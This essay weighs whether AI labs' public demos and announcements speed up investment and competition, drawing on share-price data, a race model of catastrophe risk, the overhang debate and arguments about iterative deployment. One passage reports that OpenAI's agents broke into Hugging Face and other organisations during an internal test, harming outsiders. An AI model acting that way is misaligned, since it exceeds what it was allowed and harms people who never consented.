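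New competitors also arrived in 2023, including Mistral in France, Elon Musk's xAI, and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. ChatGPT was probably one reason among several. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had been buying large numbers of AI chips before ChatGPT launched, and other serious competitors already existed, including Anthropic (founded in 2021) and the Chinese labs MiniMax (2021) and Zhipu AI (2019).

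### Market reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

By 2025 shares in some labs and their chip suppliers were publicly traded, so investors' reactions to a rival's release could be tracked daily. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, though outside analysts later questioned them.

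Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was also close to the best models of its day, but its price advantage was much smaller. Running a standard set of tests cost about $2,440 with K3 and $3,440 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so K3 was 29% cheaper.

In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared share price changes after the two releases. Guided by market commentary, he chose a window of a few days for each release and calculated the percentage change from the first day's closing price to the last day's.

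| | After R1 (24–27 January 2025) | After K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | -1.5% | -1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology companies) | -3.0% | -3.1% |
| SOX index (chip companies) | -9.1% | -5.8% |
| Nvidia | -17.0% | -4.6% |
| Alphabet | -4.2% | -6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | -5.2% |
| Microsoft | -2.1% | -0.5% |
| MiniMax | no data | -17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | -35.1% |

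The two broad US indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga attributes this to what investors learned from each release. R1 suggested that a lab could build a leading model so cheaply that the industry might need fewer chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. K3 added one more supplier at existing prices, which was worst for the labs most like Moonshot. Large Chinese companies with other businesses suffered much less. Alibaba fell 0.7% and Tencent 1.3%, while Xiaomi rose 3.9%.

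These figures do not measure what the releases caused. Economists who want to do that usually estimate how a share would have moved anyway and subtract it:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly it usually moves with the market. Suppose Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 2. The 1.5% fall in the S&P 500 would then account for 3 of the 17 percentage points Nvidia lost, leaving 14. Taboga did not make this adjustment, and it would not have removed the effect of other news about chip companies on the same days. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows. The window for K3 also overlapped a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that one cannot even treat the declines as upper limits, because other news may have pushed prices up.

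Investors who sold Nvidia for fear of weaker demand were wrong about the following year. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion in the same period a year later. Use of AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading US labs fell from 64% to 23%, but their use still grew nearly fortyfold. Taboga sees this growth as an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of a resource in total when it becomes cheaper to use. He may be right, but AI use was already growing, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without R1.

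A rival's announcement can lower share prices even as spending on AI goes up. A share price depends on the profits investors expect one company to keep, whereas Karnofsky's premise is about the total resources going into AI. If two labs respond to each other by spending more on training and charging less, both may become less valuable while the technology advances faster. The losses of January 2025 were therefore not a sign that R1 had slowed AI down.

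### Separating publicity from capability

Isolating the effect of publicity would require a demo with no new product behind it, or a capability that stayed the same while its publicity changed. Researchers could then compare funding offers, hiring or rivals' plans before and after. No controlled study of this kind appears to exist. Google's Gemini video, which made the model look more capable than it was, is not a clean test because Google announced the models on the same day, giving investors real news to consider as well.

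AlphaGo comes closer to isolating the effect of publicity. In January 2016, DeepMind reported in Nature that the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. Specialists therefore had the main scientific news more than a month before the Seoul match, yet Park announced her fund only after it. The match did reveal something new about AlphaGo's ability, because Lee was a much stronger player than Fan. But to a government planning its industrial policy, that probably mattered less than the match's national audience.

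ChatGPT provides even better evidence. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that ChatGPT was not a fundamentally more capable model than its predecessors. The same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers build a model into their own software. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that the models' raw abilities did not differ much on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Google's managers raised the alarm only after ordinary people had begun using the chatbot in huge numbers. Attention and ease of use evidently mattered a great deal, since capability had barely changed. But Google had reason to worry about losing customers as well as about publicity, because a million people putting their questions to a rival's chatbot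 would have threatened its search business even without press coverage.

The reaction to R1 also came later than the information behind it. DeepSeek had published its estimate of $5.6 million for training the underlying model, V3, in a technical report on 27 December 2024. R1 was available from 20 January, but market prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on its popularity and outside analyses had circulated. R1 added to the December report by showing that a model built on one trained so cheaply could reason well, but most investors took several days to act on that. They may have needed time to check a surprising claim, and the story may also have taken time to spread.

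Demos can also raise money without any publicity. Before Microsoft made its first investment of $1 billion in 2019, Altman flew to Seattle several times to show OpenAI's models to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Kahn reports that Nadella wanted splashy demos to show off Microsoft's skill in AI, and that OpenAI excelled at producing them. OpenAI had no significant product at the time, so existing sales don't explain the investment. The companies had other reasons to work together, as OpenAI needed the kind of computing cluster that Microsoft was building, but the deal still supports the claim that demos attract money. It also suggests that a lab could stop giving public demos and still impress investors in private. Restraint would then cost the lab less funding than it might fear, but would also do less to slow the flow of money.

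### First showings and later releases

Some of the strongest evidence for Karnofsky's premise concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the most important factor in helping other organisations build models like it, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training software. DeepMind and Google's own AI groups already had the engineers, data and computers they needed, but they had not yet appreciated how useful such models were, or how predictably a model improves with more data and computing power. DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, by December 2020.

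Rethink Priorities also estimated how long the discovery would have taken without OpenAI's papers. Its central guess was that another group would have built a model like GPT-3, or found the pattern of improvement behind it, about six months later. It gave a 90% chance that the delay would have been between one and 18 months. These figures are a researcher's judgement, and the range is wide. The estimate also concerns papers as much as demos, which fits Karnofsky's advice to publish fewer breakthrough papers. If the central guess is right, a lab that keeps quiet about a major discovery can delay its rivals by months.

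But few organisations could act on what they had learned. Computing power was the main obstacle to building a similar model, followed by expertise. GPT-3 cost OpenAI an estimated $49 million in computing, including trial runs, and Meta took until May 2022 to publish a successful replication. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that every such model built in the first two years had involved a company that specialised in machine learning and had more than $10 million. Researchers at rich labs learned from GPT-3 that large models worked. Investors later saw from ChatGPT that ordinary people wanted to use them, which helped newer labs to pay for the computers.

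Once rivals know that something is possible, they learn less from another release, but it may still affect when they release their own models. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that labs feel pressure to answer a competitor's breakthrough quickly, and often cut planned safety tests short to do so. They assert this without testing it. What happened after K3 is consistent with their claim about speed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days later, and Google also introduced new models. But nobody can train a leading model from scratch in a few days, so K3 can have affected only the timing of Opus 5's release, if it had any effect at all. Some commentators suspect that US labs hold back finished models so they can respond to rivals' releases, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

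Competition may also have weakened OpenAI's restraint in 2022. The company had limited access to DALL-E 2 for fear of misuse, but a former employee told Kahn that it quickly reversed this when Midjourney and Stability AI launched rival image generators. OpenAI said it had widened access only after careful testing. If the former employee is right, rivals' releases can speed up a lab even when the lab learns nothing new from them about what is possible.

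Dozens of language models existed when DeepSeek released R1, but its price still surprised people, and labs responded over the following months. OpenAI, which had long kept its best language models closed, published open-weight models in August 2025, and several Chinese labs released new ones too. K3 was not comparably surprising. The premise that publicity brings in money and competitors is therefore strongest for results that change what people believe is possible or worth paying for, and weak for another model with familiar capabilities at a familiar price. A lab may not know in advance which kind of result it has. OpenAI's employees had worked with the models behind ChatGPT for months, and even the most optimistic of them underestimated its first-week use by a factor of ten.

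## Whether faster progress leaves less time to prepare

If publicity attracts money and competitors, and powerful AI arrives sooner as a result, people will have less time to prepare. That loss matters only if they would have used the extra time well. Labs might also make up for the lost time by slowing down later, once their systems became dangerous. Whether they would depends on what each lab gains by staying ahead.

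### Why competing labs go too fast

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable. The more computing power a lab uses to make its models more capable, the sooner it reaches the end of the period.

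Each lab wants to finish early because one of them will win a large commercial prize, and a head start improves its odds. In the main scenario, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one in three. But speed also raises the risk of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces this risk, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. However, it also spends longer at that level, exposed to the remaining risk.

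When a lab chooses its speed, it ignores the danger it creates for the other two. It also counts a better chance of winning the prize as a gain, although its rivals' chances fall by the same total amount. If all three labs finished a month earlier, each lab's chance of winning would stay the same.

Gan measures the benefit of delay by how much one more month would lower the cumulative hazard, which is the danger added up over the whole period. A racing lab accepts another month only if the reduction is at least

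N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab minds waiting. κ (kappa) measures how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three labs, only the discount rate would remain, so a month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.25%, whereas a racing lab would need a reduction 33 times as large.

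| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
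| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Removing the contest for the prize first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the contest would account for only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%.

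### What the model assumes

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs to the model. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set κ at the value that makes labs choose that share. Setting κ this way attributes to the contest whatever speed the other pressures cannot explain.

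If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21, and the contest accounts for 44% of that gap on average. If the chance is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes labs settle on the assumed half. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10%. Those estimates were not specifically for a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is rough, but a reader who shares the researchers' view should not rely on the figures in the table.

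The model's most important assumption for Karnofsky's argument is that people learn something useful in the extra time. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level by almost two thirds. If people learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. The model therefore assumes much of Karnofsky's third premise. It also starts when AI can already do the engineering, so it is a poor guide to how much a lost month mattered in 2016 or 2023, when, as Karnofsky later said, people were not doing very much with the time.

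Gan does not model publicity, but publicity could change two of his inputs. It could attract another lab, and a fourth lab shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to 14.6. It could also make the prize look bigger. When the prize rises from a quarter to three quarters of what the labs stand to gain, the share of computing power they devote to capability research rises from 8.4% to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 49% to 81%. At 95% they have no more computing power to move into research, so more excitement would not speed them up further. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless, so it leaves out the most direct effect of publicity, which is more money for chips.

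One of Gan's results seems to contradict Karnofsky's advice to publish fewer breakthrough papers. Gan calculates that if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. But real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's model also averages the labs' contributions instead of adding them, so pooling knowledge doesn't speed up research in the model, though it might in reality. A demo reveals much less than full publication, since it shows rivals that something is possible and valuable but not how to do it.

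### The overhang objection

Some researchers argue that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. When development is slow, spare computing power, untried methods and other means of quick progress build up into an "overhang". When somebody eventually uses it, capabilities jump while people are unprepared. On this view, early progress spreads the change over a longer period.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, argued in an essay that if researchers avoided a training method based on human feedback, people would underestimate AI for longer and then face a more abrupt change. Conjecture, an AI safety company, criticised the essay in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), and Christiano defended his view in a comment.

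Christiano supposed in his comment that making AI look as good now as it otherwise would in a year brings the arrival of powerful AI forward by only half a year. The shift is smaller because progress also depends on slower work, such as making better chips, training people and building products. He also thought a year shortly before powerful AI arrives was worth more than a year now, because people work harder on a danger they can see, and safety researchers can study systems more like the dangerous ones. If the later year is worth twice as much, losing a year now and gaining half a year then breaks even.

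Christiano worked out only that one case, but his reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose publicity makes a capability visible v months earlier and brings transformative AI forward by a months. People lose v quiet months, before the capability attracted attention. The visible period starts v months earlier and ends a months earlier, so it grows by v − a months. The exchange breaks even when one visible month is worth

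v / (v − a)

quiet months. With invented dates, suppose that people would have noticed the capability in five years and that transformative AI would have arrived in ten. If v is 12 and a is 6, people notice it in four years and transformative AI arrives in nine and a half. The quiet period shrinks from five years to four, while the visible period grows from five years to five and a half.

| Capability becomes visible earlier by (v) | Transformative AI arrives earlier by (a) | Quiet months a visible month must be worth |
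|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2 |
| 12 months | 9 months | 4 |
| 12 months | 11 months | 12 |

If a equals v, the visible period does not grow and the exchange is a pure loss. The answer depends heavily on a, which nobody has measured. Christiano called his half-year "very plausible" but offered no data. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, replied with preliminary findings that large advances in AI and other technologies did not seem to slow the progress that followed. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and the statistics far from rigorous. Still, the findings are some evidence against the idea that early progress is offset by slower progress later.

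Publicity may also do worse by this formula than the technical improvements Christiano had in mind. Investment is one of the slow processes that he expected to hold progress back, and publicity speeds it up directly. Another commenter under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* thought that using up an overhang was clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly do so anyway and it had no further effect on progress. A demo that attracts investors fails the second condition if, among other things, it leads anyone to spend more money sooner.

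Conjecture also argued that small advances compound, so a slight push today brings dangerous AI much closer. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, answered that this does not follow even if progress is exponential, because a push worth one month of progress brings every later milestone one month closer, however far away it is. Shah is right about a single advance, but a demo that brings in lasting investment might raise the speed of progress, which would bring more distant milestones forward by more. If progress became permanently 1% faster, a milestone ten years away would come about five weeks sooner, and one five years away about two and a half weeks sooner.

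Whether restraint causes a jump also depends on how it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers a policy that limits the computing power used for training. Rapid progress follows only if the limit suddenly disappears and labs can largely catch up to where they would have been. A lab that stops giving demos may not have limited its research. It may accumulate results that outsiders don't know about, and announcing them all at once would surprise people in the way Christiano feared. But if the lack of publicity has kept money out, the lab will have fewer results to reveal, and new investors will still need time to build data centres.

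The value of a visible month is just as uncertain as a. Christiano thought most of the safety community's work was worth less than a tenth of what similar work would be worth closer to a catastrophe. At ten to one, the exchange would be worthwhile even if 12 months of earlier visibility brought transformative AI almost 11 months closer. But he gave that ratio for safety research, and he used two to one for years as a whole. The section "The argument that the public needs to see what AI can do" covers whether people prepare better for what they can see.

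Christiano thought faster progress had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and that by 2023 it was bad on balance, though less so than it appeared. The formula helps explain why the date matters. Before GPT-3, few people were preparing, so losing a month mattered little. In 2026 governments and large safety teams are already working on the problem, so a month lost now is also one in which the problem is visible. For faster progress to help, the months regained later would have to be more valuable still, perhaps because AI systems will by then do much of the safety research.

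Christiano's argument also favours some kinds of publicity over others. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he says that sharing information about what existing systems can and cannot do, such as test results and discussions of a system's strengths and weaknesses, significantly reduces risk, even if it increases investment. A lab can share this information without a showy launch.

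### Whether it is too late

A more practical objection in 2026 is that investment in AI is already so large that one more demo can hardly matter. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Karnofsky was right in 2023 that investment had plenty of room to grow. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI that year was worth as much as $10 billion, about 2% of the value of Anthropic's agreements, although many of those agreements run for several years.

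Companies have already committed much of this money by contract, so future announcements cannot affect it. But they have not yet signed the next contracts, and Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors' impressions still matter.

In Gan's model, racing labs that raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 51% finish about three days sooner. Gan does not work out the resulting change in risk, but his numbers can be used to estimate that the chance of catastrophe rises by about 0.2 percentage points in the main scenario and 0.1 in the milder one. These increases are small, but to someone who accepts the model's assumptions they are large compared with the usual benefits of a product launch. The objection therefore shows that one demo matters less than it once did. Showing that it does not matter at all would also require rejecting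 the high estimates of danger that led Karnofsky to give the advice.

### Whether someone else will make the same announcement

A lab may also reason that if it stays quiet, a rival will soon show the same thing. The delay could be months, as Rethink Priorities estimated for GPT-3, or only days if several labs are close to the same result.

Conjecture warned against assuming that what is obvious to one researcher is obvious to everyone. Few people worked on the most advanced models before ChatGPT, and good ideas could go unused for years. Conjecture's example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step. Players of the text game AI Dungeon had reportedly discovered it years before it became widely known. Christiano doubted that this gap had caused much delay, because the technique became popular around the time models became good enough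 to benefit from it. He added that any effect on the pace of AI must have come almost entirely through investment. If so, even a technique that others would soon have found could bring powerful AI closer by impressing investors early.

Conjecture also pointed out that many small accelerations add up if everyone excuses their own by saying that others would do the same. As Shah replied, this excuse only shows that the harm is small, and gives nobody a positive reason to go ahead. It also reduces the benefit, because a lab that says a rival was about to give the same demo cannot also take much credit for informing the public.

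Restraint by one lab does reduce the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own work becoming safer, so a lab that stopped giving demos but continued its research at full speed would achieve much less.

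All the labs could agree to hold back, but Gan finds that a voluntary pledge to slow research would not last, because each lab would gain by breaking it. A pledge not to stage public demonstrations has the advantage that no lab could break it secretly. Labs would still be tempted to break it openly, or to move their demos into private meetings with investors.

### Whether a careful lab needs publicity to lead

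People at labs that care about safety are the most likely to take Karnofsky's advice seriously, but they also have a particular reason to ignore it. They may think their lab has to remain among the leaders so that it can study the most dangerous models and influence how others behave. Publicity brings in the money and researchers the lab needs to stay there, which is one of the tradeoffs Karnofsky acknowledged.

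One commenter on Conjecture's post applied this test to two labs in 2023. He judged that OpenAI was probably making catastrophe more likely, while Anthropic could more easily do more good than harm, because it sped up progress less and had a more credible claim to be safer than its competitors. He was still uneasy about Anthropic's plan and would not have pursued it himself. His verdict depends on a judgement of character that outsiders can hardly check, and staff at almost any lab could make the same judgement in their own favour. If they all do, every lab advertises its progress to stay ahead of those it considers less careful, and all of them advance faster with little change in their order. Governments can reason in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but Rosenbacke and colleagues note that he thinks democracies'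 perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far they can slow down.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% when two labs race and 75% when a third joins that is no safer than the others. A careful newcomer would therefore need to reduce the danger by at least 22 percentage points, through safer models of its own or by changing how the others behave, just to offset its arrival. The model may overstate this figure, but a careful lab does add to the competition it hopes to make safer.

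A lab may also have less influence on the others than it expects. If all three labs raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set their pace.

The case for leading is a case for having money and researchers, which a lab can often get without a public spectacle. OpenAI won Microsoft's first investment without one. To justify a showy launch, a careful lab would need to explain what the launch brings that private demonstrations, sober papers and ordinary sales do not. A small, little-known lab may have a good answer if customers and recruits have no other way of hearing about it. A lab that can sign computing agreements worth hundreds of billions of dollars would find that harder to argue.

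## The argument that the public needs to see what AI can do

Karnofsky's fourth premise is that the harm from lost time outweighs the benefit of publicity. People who reject it generally argue that nobody can prepare for something they have not seen, but they disagree about who needs to see what. OpenAI wants ordinary people to use AI systems as the systems improve. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants outsiders to know what labs have built internally. Others want officials to watch a system at work before its release. A lab could do any of these without the others, and only the last requires a demonstration.

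### Iterative deployment

Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive models early so that society can adjust step by step. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in the same month as Karnofsky's essay, argues that a gradual transition lets people "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" and gives governments time to put regulation in place. The company added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very hard to plan without experience. It also thought people should work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low.

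This argument depends on several conditions. Each model must be only somewhat more capable than the last, so that the transition is gradual, and any harm it does must be small enough to put right. People and institutions must respond before the next model arrives, and what they learned from the old one must still apply. The releases must also not attract so much money and competition that faster development cancels out the time they were meant to give people to adapt. OpenAI recognised this last danger. It wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because deployment was "accelerating an unsafe race", but it did not say how it would recognise such a shift.

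In a 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues asked experts whether labs should avoid deploying models "much more capable than any existing models". Of 37 respondents, 21 agreed and six disagreed, the highest rate of disagreement with any statement in the survey. More supported deploying powerful models in stages, with 47 of 51 agreeing. Staged release gives people time to find a model's faults, but it does not reduce the gap in capability between that model and the previous one. That gap can be very large, as it was between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

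Governments have also responded slowly. After Altman testified to Congress in May 2023, he expected it to create a basic regulatory framework for advanced AI. By September 2026 it had not, which Altman attributed partly to the technology changing too quickly, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra in that time. If Altman is right, rapid releases gave legislators more to see but also made it harder for them to act. Karnofsky had expected something like this, writing on Cold Takes that he doubted society could adapt to risks as they happened, because he expected change to be explosively fast once AI became powerful enough.

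OpenAI still defends the policy but no longer relies on it alone. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", and added that OpenAI must also make its systems safe and continue its alignment research. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that would enable the world to slow the most advanced development when necessary, so that society can keep pace. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. There would be less need for such measures if society could adjust to each release in time.

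Altman also defended the policy at the New York Times' DealBook conference that month. He said that facing reality was the only way OpenAI knew to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. He described recent break-ins by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face and other organisations as lessons in that process. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so OpenAI learned from it before any public release, and it harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The incident is a reason to test carefully and report what happens, but it gives little support for releasing models early.

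OpenAI also cites its experience with GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 it held back the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Altman now calls that worry misplaced, but says it led the company to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, disputes this account, arguing that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already iterative and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but OpenAI could not have been sure of that beforehand, and the delay did little harm.

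The release of Astra in September 2026 is a clearer example of what iterative deployment can achieve. OpenAI first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). A company that repairs its software before attackers have a similar tool is better prepared, and anyone can check this. To make the repairs, it needs access to the model or a list of the faults the model found, but not a showy launch.

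### The case against secret development

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI was bad for humanity because it would intensify the race. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he explains why he changed his mind. He guessed in 2025 that labs typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expects that delay to become much more dangerous once AI can do AI research, because a lab could then use one secret system to build several stronger ones before outsiders knew about the first.

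Kokotajlo predicts that a lab's leaders would want to keep such a system secret, for fear of a public backlash, faster rivals or a government shutdown. Only a few dozen people would then check whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and government officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. He thinks this group would most likely end up with a system that it wrongly believed to be safe. If the system were safe, the same few people might hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

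Kokotajlo no longer thinks that announcing milestones would speed up rivals much, because he expects them to race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about the milestones through spying. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

That comparison is less convincing for rivals without an intelligence service. A competing American lab, or a developer of open models, may know much less about a lab's internal systems than the Chinese government does. If Rethink Priorities is right, OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 saved rivals months. Kokotajlo could reply that the leading labs had not yet committed to such models in 2020 but have since. That is a good reply about labs, but investors may still provide more money after an impressive announcement.

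AI Futures Project lists the disclosures Kokotajlo wants from labs. Labs would publish the best scores of their internal models once those models reached an agreed level. They would let at least ten thousand outside researchers test every model still in use inside the lab, under close monitoring. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument that their systems do not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it openly. If a lab has 50 people on this work, ten thousand outsiders would be 200 times as many. Kokotajlo expects between 10 and 1,000 times more brainpower to go into the problem. He would still keep the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists.

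None of this requires a flashy demo, so Kokotajlo's position is compatible with much of Karnofsky's advice. They disagree about whether labs should report breakthroughs at all. Kokotajlo's case is strongest for systems that could speed up AI research or hide their faults, and it gives no reason to promote an ordinary product.

Altman has made a related argument about power in favour of wide release. In August 2026 he wrote that it was not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Benzinga's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Astra AI Will Be ‘Generally Available’* (2026). But to object to how a lab is using its power, people need to know what its models do, and they can know this without being able to use them. Even a paying customer may be using last month's model with no idea what the lab is running internally.

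### Demonstrations for policymakers

In the 2023 expert survey, only one respondent proposed demonstrations for policymakers and the public before deployment. Another wanted labs to help both groups understand AI better. Respondents also rated a simpler way of informing officials, and 37 of 51 agreed that labs should notify the appropriate government body before deploying a powerful model. People at labs agreed less strongly than academics, with mean scores of 0.55 and 1.45, but the difference was not statistically significant.

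In *Import AI 410*, Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark (2025) describes a difficulty that a demonstration might ease. He imagines a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a war, rising prices and terrorist plots, and who has to take time from these problems to learn about AI. Some experts tell her that the technology is mostly nonsense, others that it matters a great deal but the government should leave it alone, and others that it will probably kill everyone. If she decides to negotiate with the companies, they will have more staff on the matter than she does and much better information.

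Clark does not propose demos as the remedy. A good demo could show the policymaker within minutes that the technology is not nonsense. It would help her much less in choosing between the experts who oppose regulation and those who fear catastrophe, because both groups already agree that AI is powerful. For that, she would need to know how the system fails and whether its makers can control it.

OpenAI gave such a demonstration in late July 2026, when Altman showed Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington before its release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra*, the company stressed that the system coordinates several agents on very hard problems over long periods, with advanced mathematics as one possible use. OpenAI soon announced that the model had found new solutions to ten difficult problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The cognitive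 scientist Gary Marcus called Astra remarkable but greatly overrated, 민 (2026) reports in *오픈AI 차세대 모델 아스트라, 美 정부 ‘사전 위험 검증’ 첫 시험대*. Marcus argued that mathematics is a special case because a computer can check the answers and developers can easily generate practice material. An official who watched Astra solve such a problem might therefore overestimate how well it would do at work whose answers a computer can't check.

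The demo did not stay private either. Three people familiar with OpenAI's plans described them to The Information, and other outlets repeated the story within days. A closed showing avoids a promotional film or stage event, but a lab that shows a striking system to many politicians should expect investors and competitors to hear about it.

Officials learn more when they can choose the tests. The Trump administration reviewed Astra before its launch under a voluntary arrangement that can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days. In that time, testers can look for weaknesses the lab did not mention. NDTV Profit notes that the White House has not published the framework, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the reviews are. Altman told Axios that working closely with government safety institutes would become more important as models improved (*Altman raises stakes on government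 scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). This kind of contact also fits more easily with Karnofsky's view, since he thought forming relationships with policymakers could be good.

### Opinion and policy after ChatGPT

The launch of ChatGPT is the best test of whether people learn from seeing AI. Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, about two weeks after the launch. By August 2023 it had risen to 52%. In June 2025 it was 50%, although models had improved greatly since 2023.

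Opinion therefore changed sharply in the months after AI became widely visible, but hardly changed as later models became more capable. Other AI news in 2023, besides ChatGPT, may also have affected opinion. In March, prominent researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May many experts signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The question is also about feelings toward AI in daily life, so someone worried about jobs or privacy would give the same answer as someone worried about a catastrophe, and neither needs an accurate idea of what AI can do.

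The figures are also evidence that people can form a view of AI without using it. Pew found that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by July 2023. If 38% of those users had been more concerned than excited to begin with, the same share as among all adults, and every other user had then become so, the national figure would have risen by about 11 percentage points. It rose by 14, so at least some of the change must have come from people who had only read or heard about AI.

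Politicians became interested over the same months. Schuett and colleagues wrote in May 2023 that AGI, once a fringe subject, had become a political topic, and that the White House had just invited the heads of several labs to discuss the risks. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing where Altman testified that month by playing a recording in which software imitated his voice and read remarks ChatGPT had written. It was an effective demo for policymakers, and no lab had to stage it because the tools were already available.

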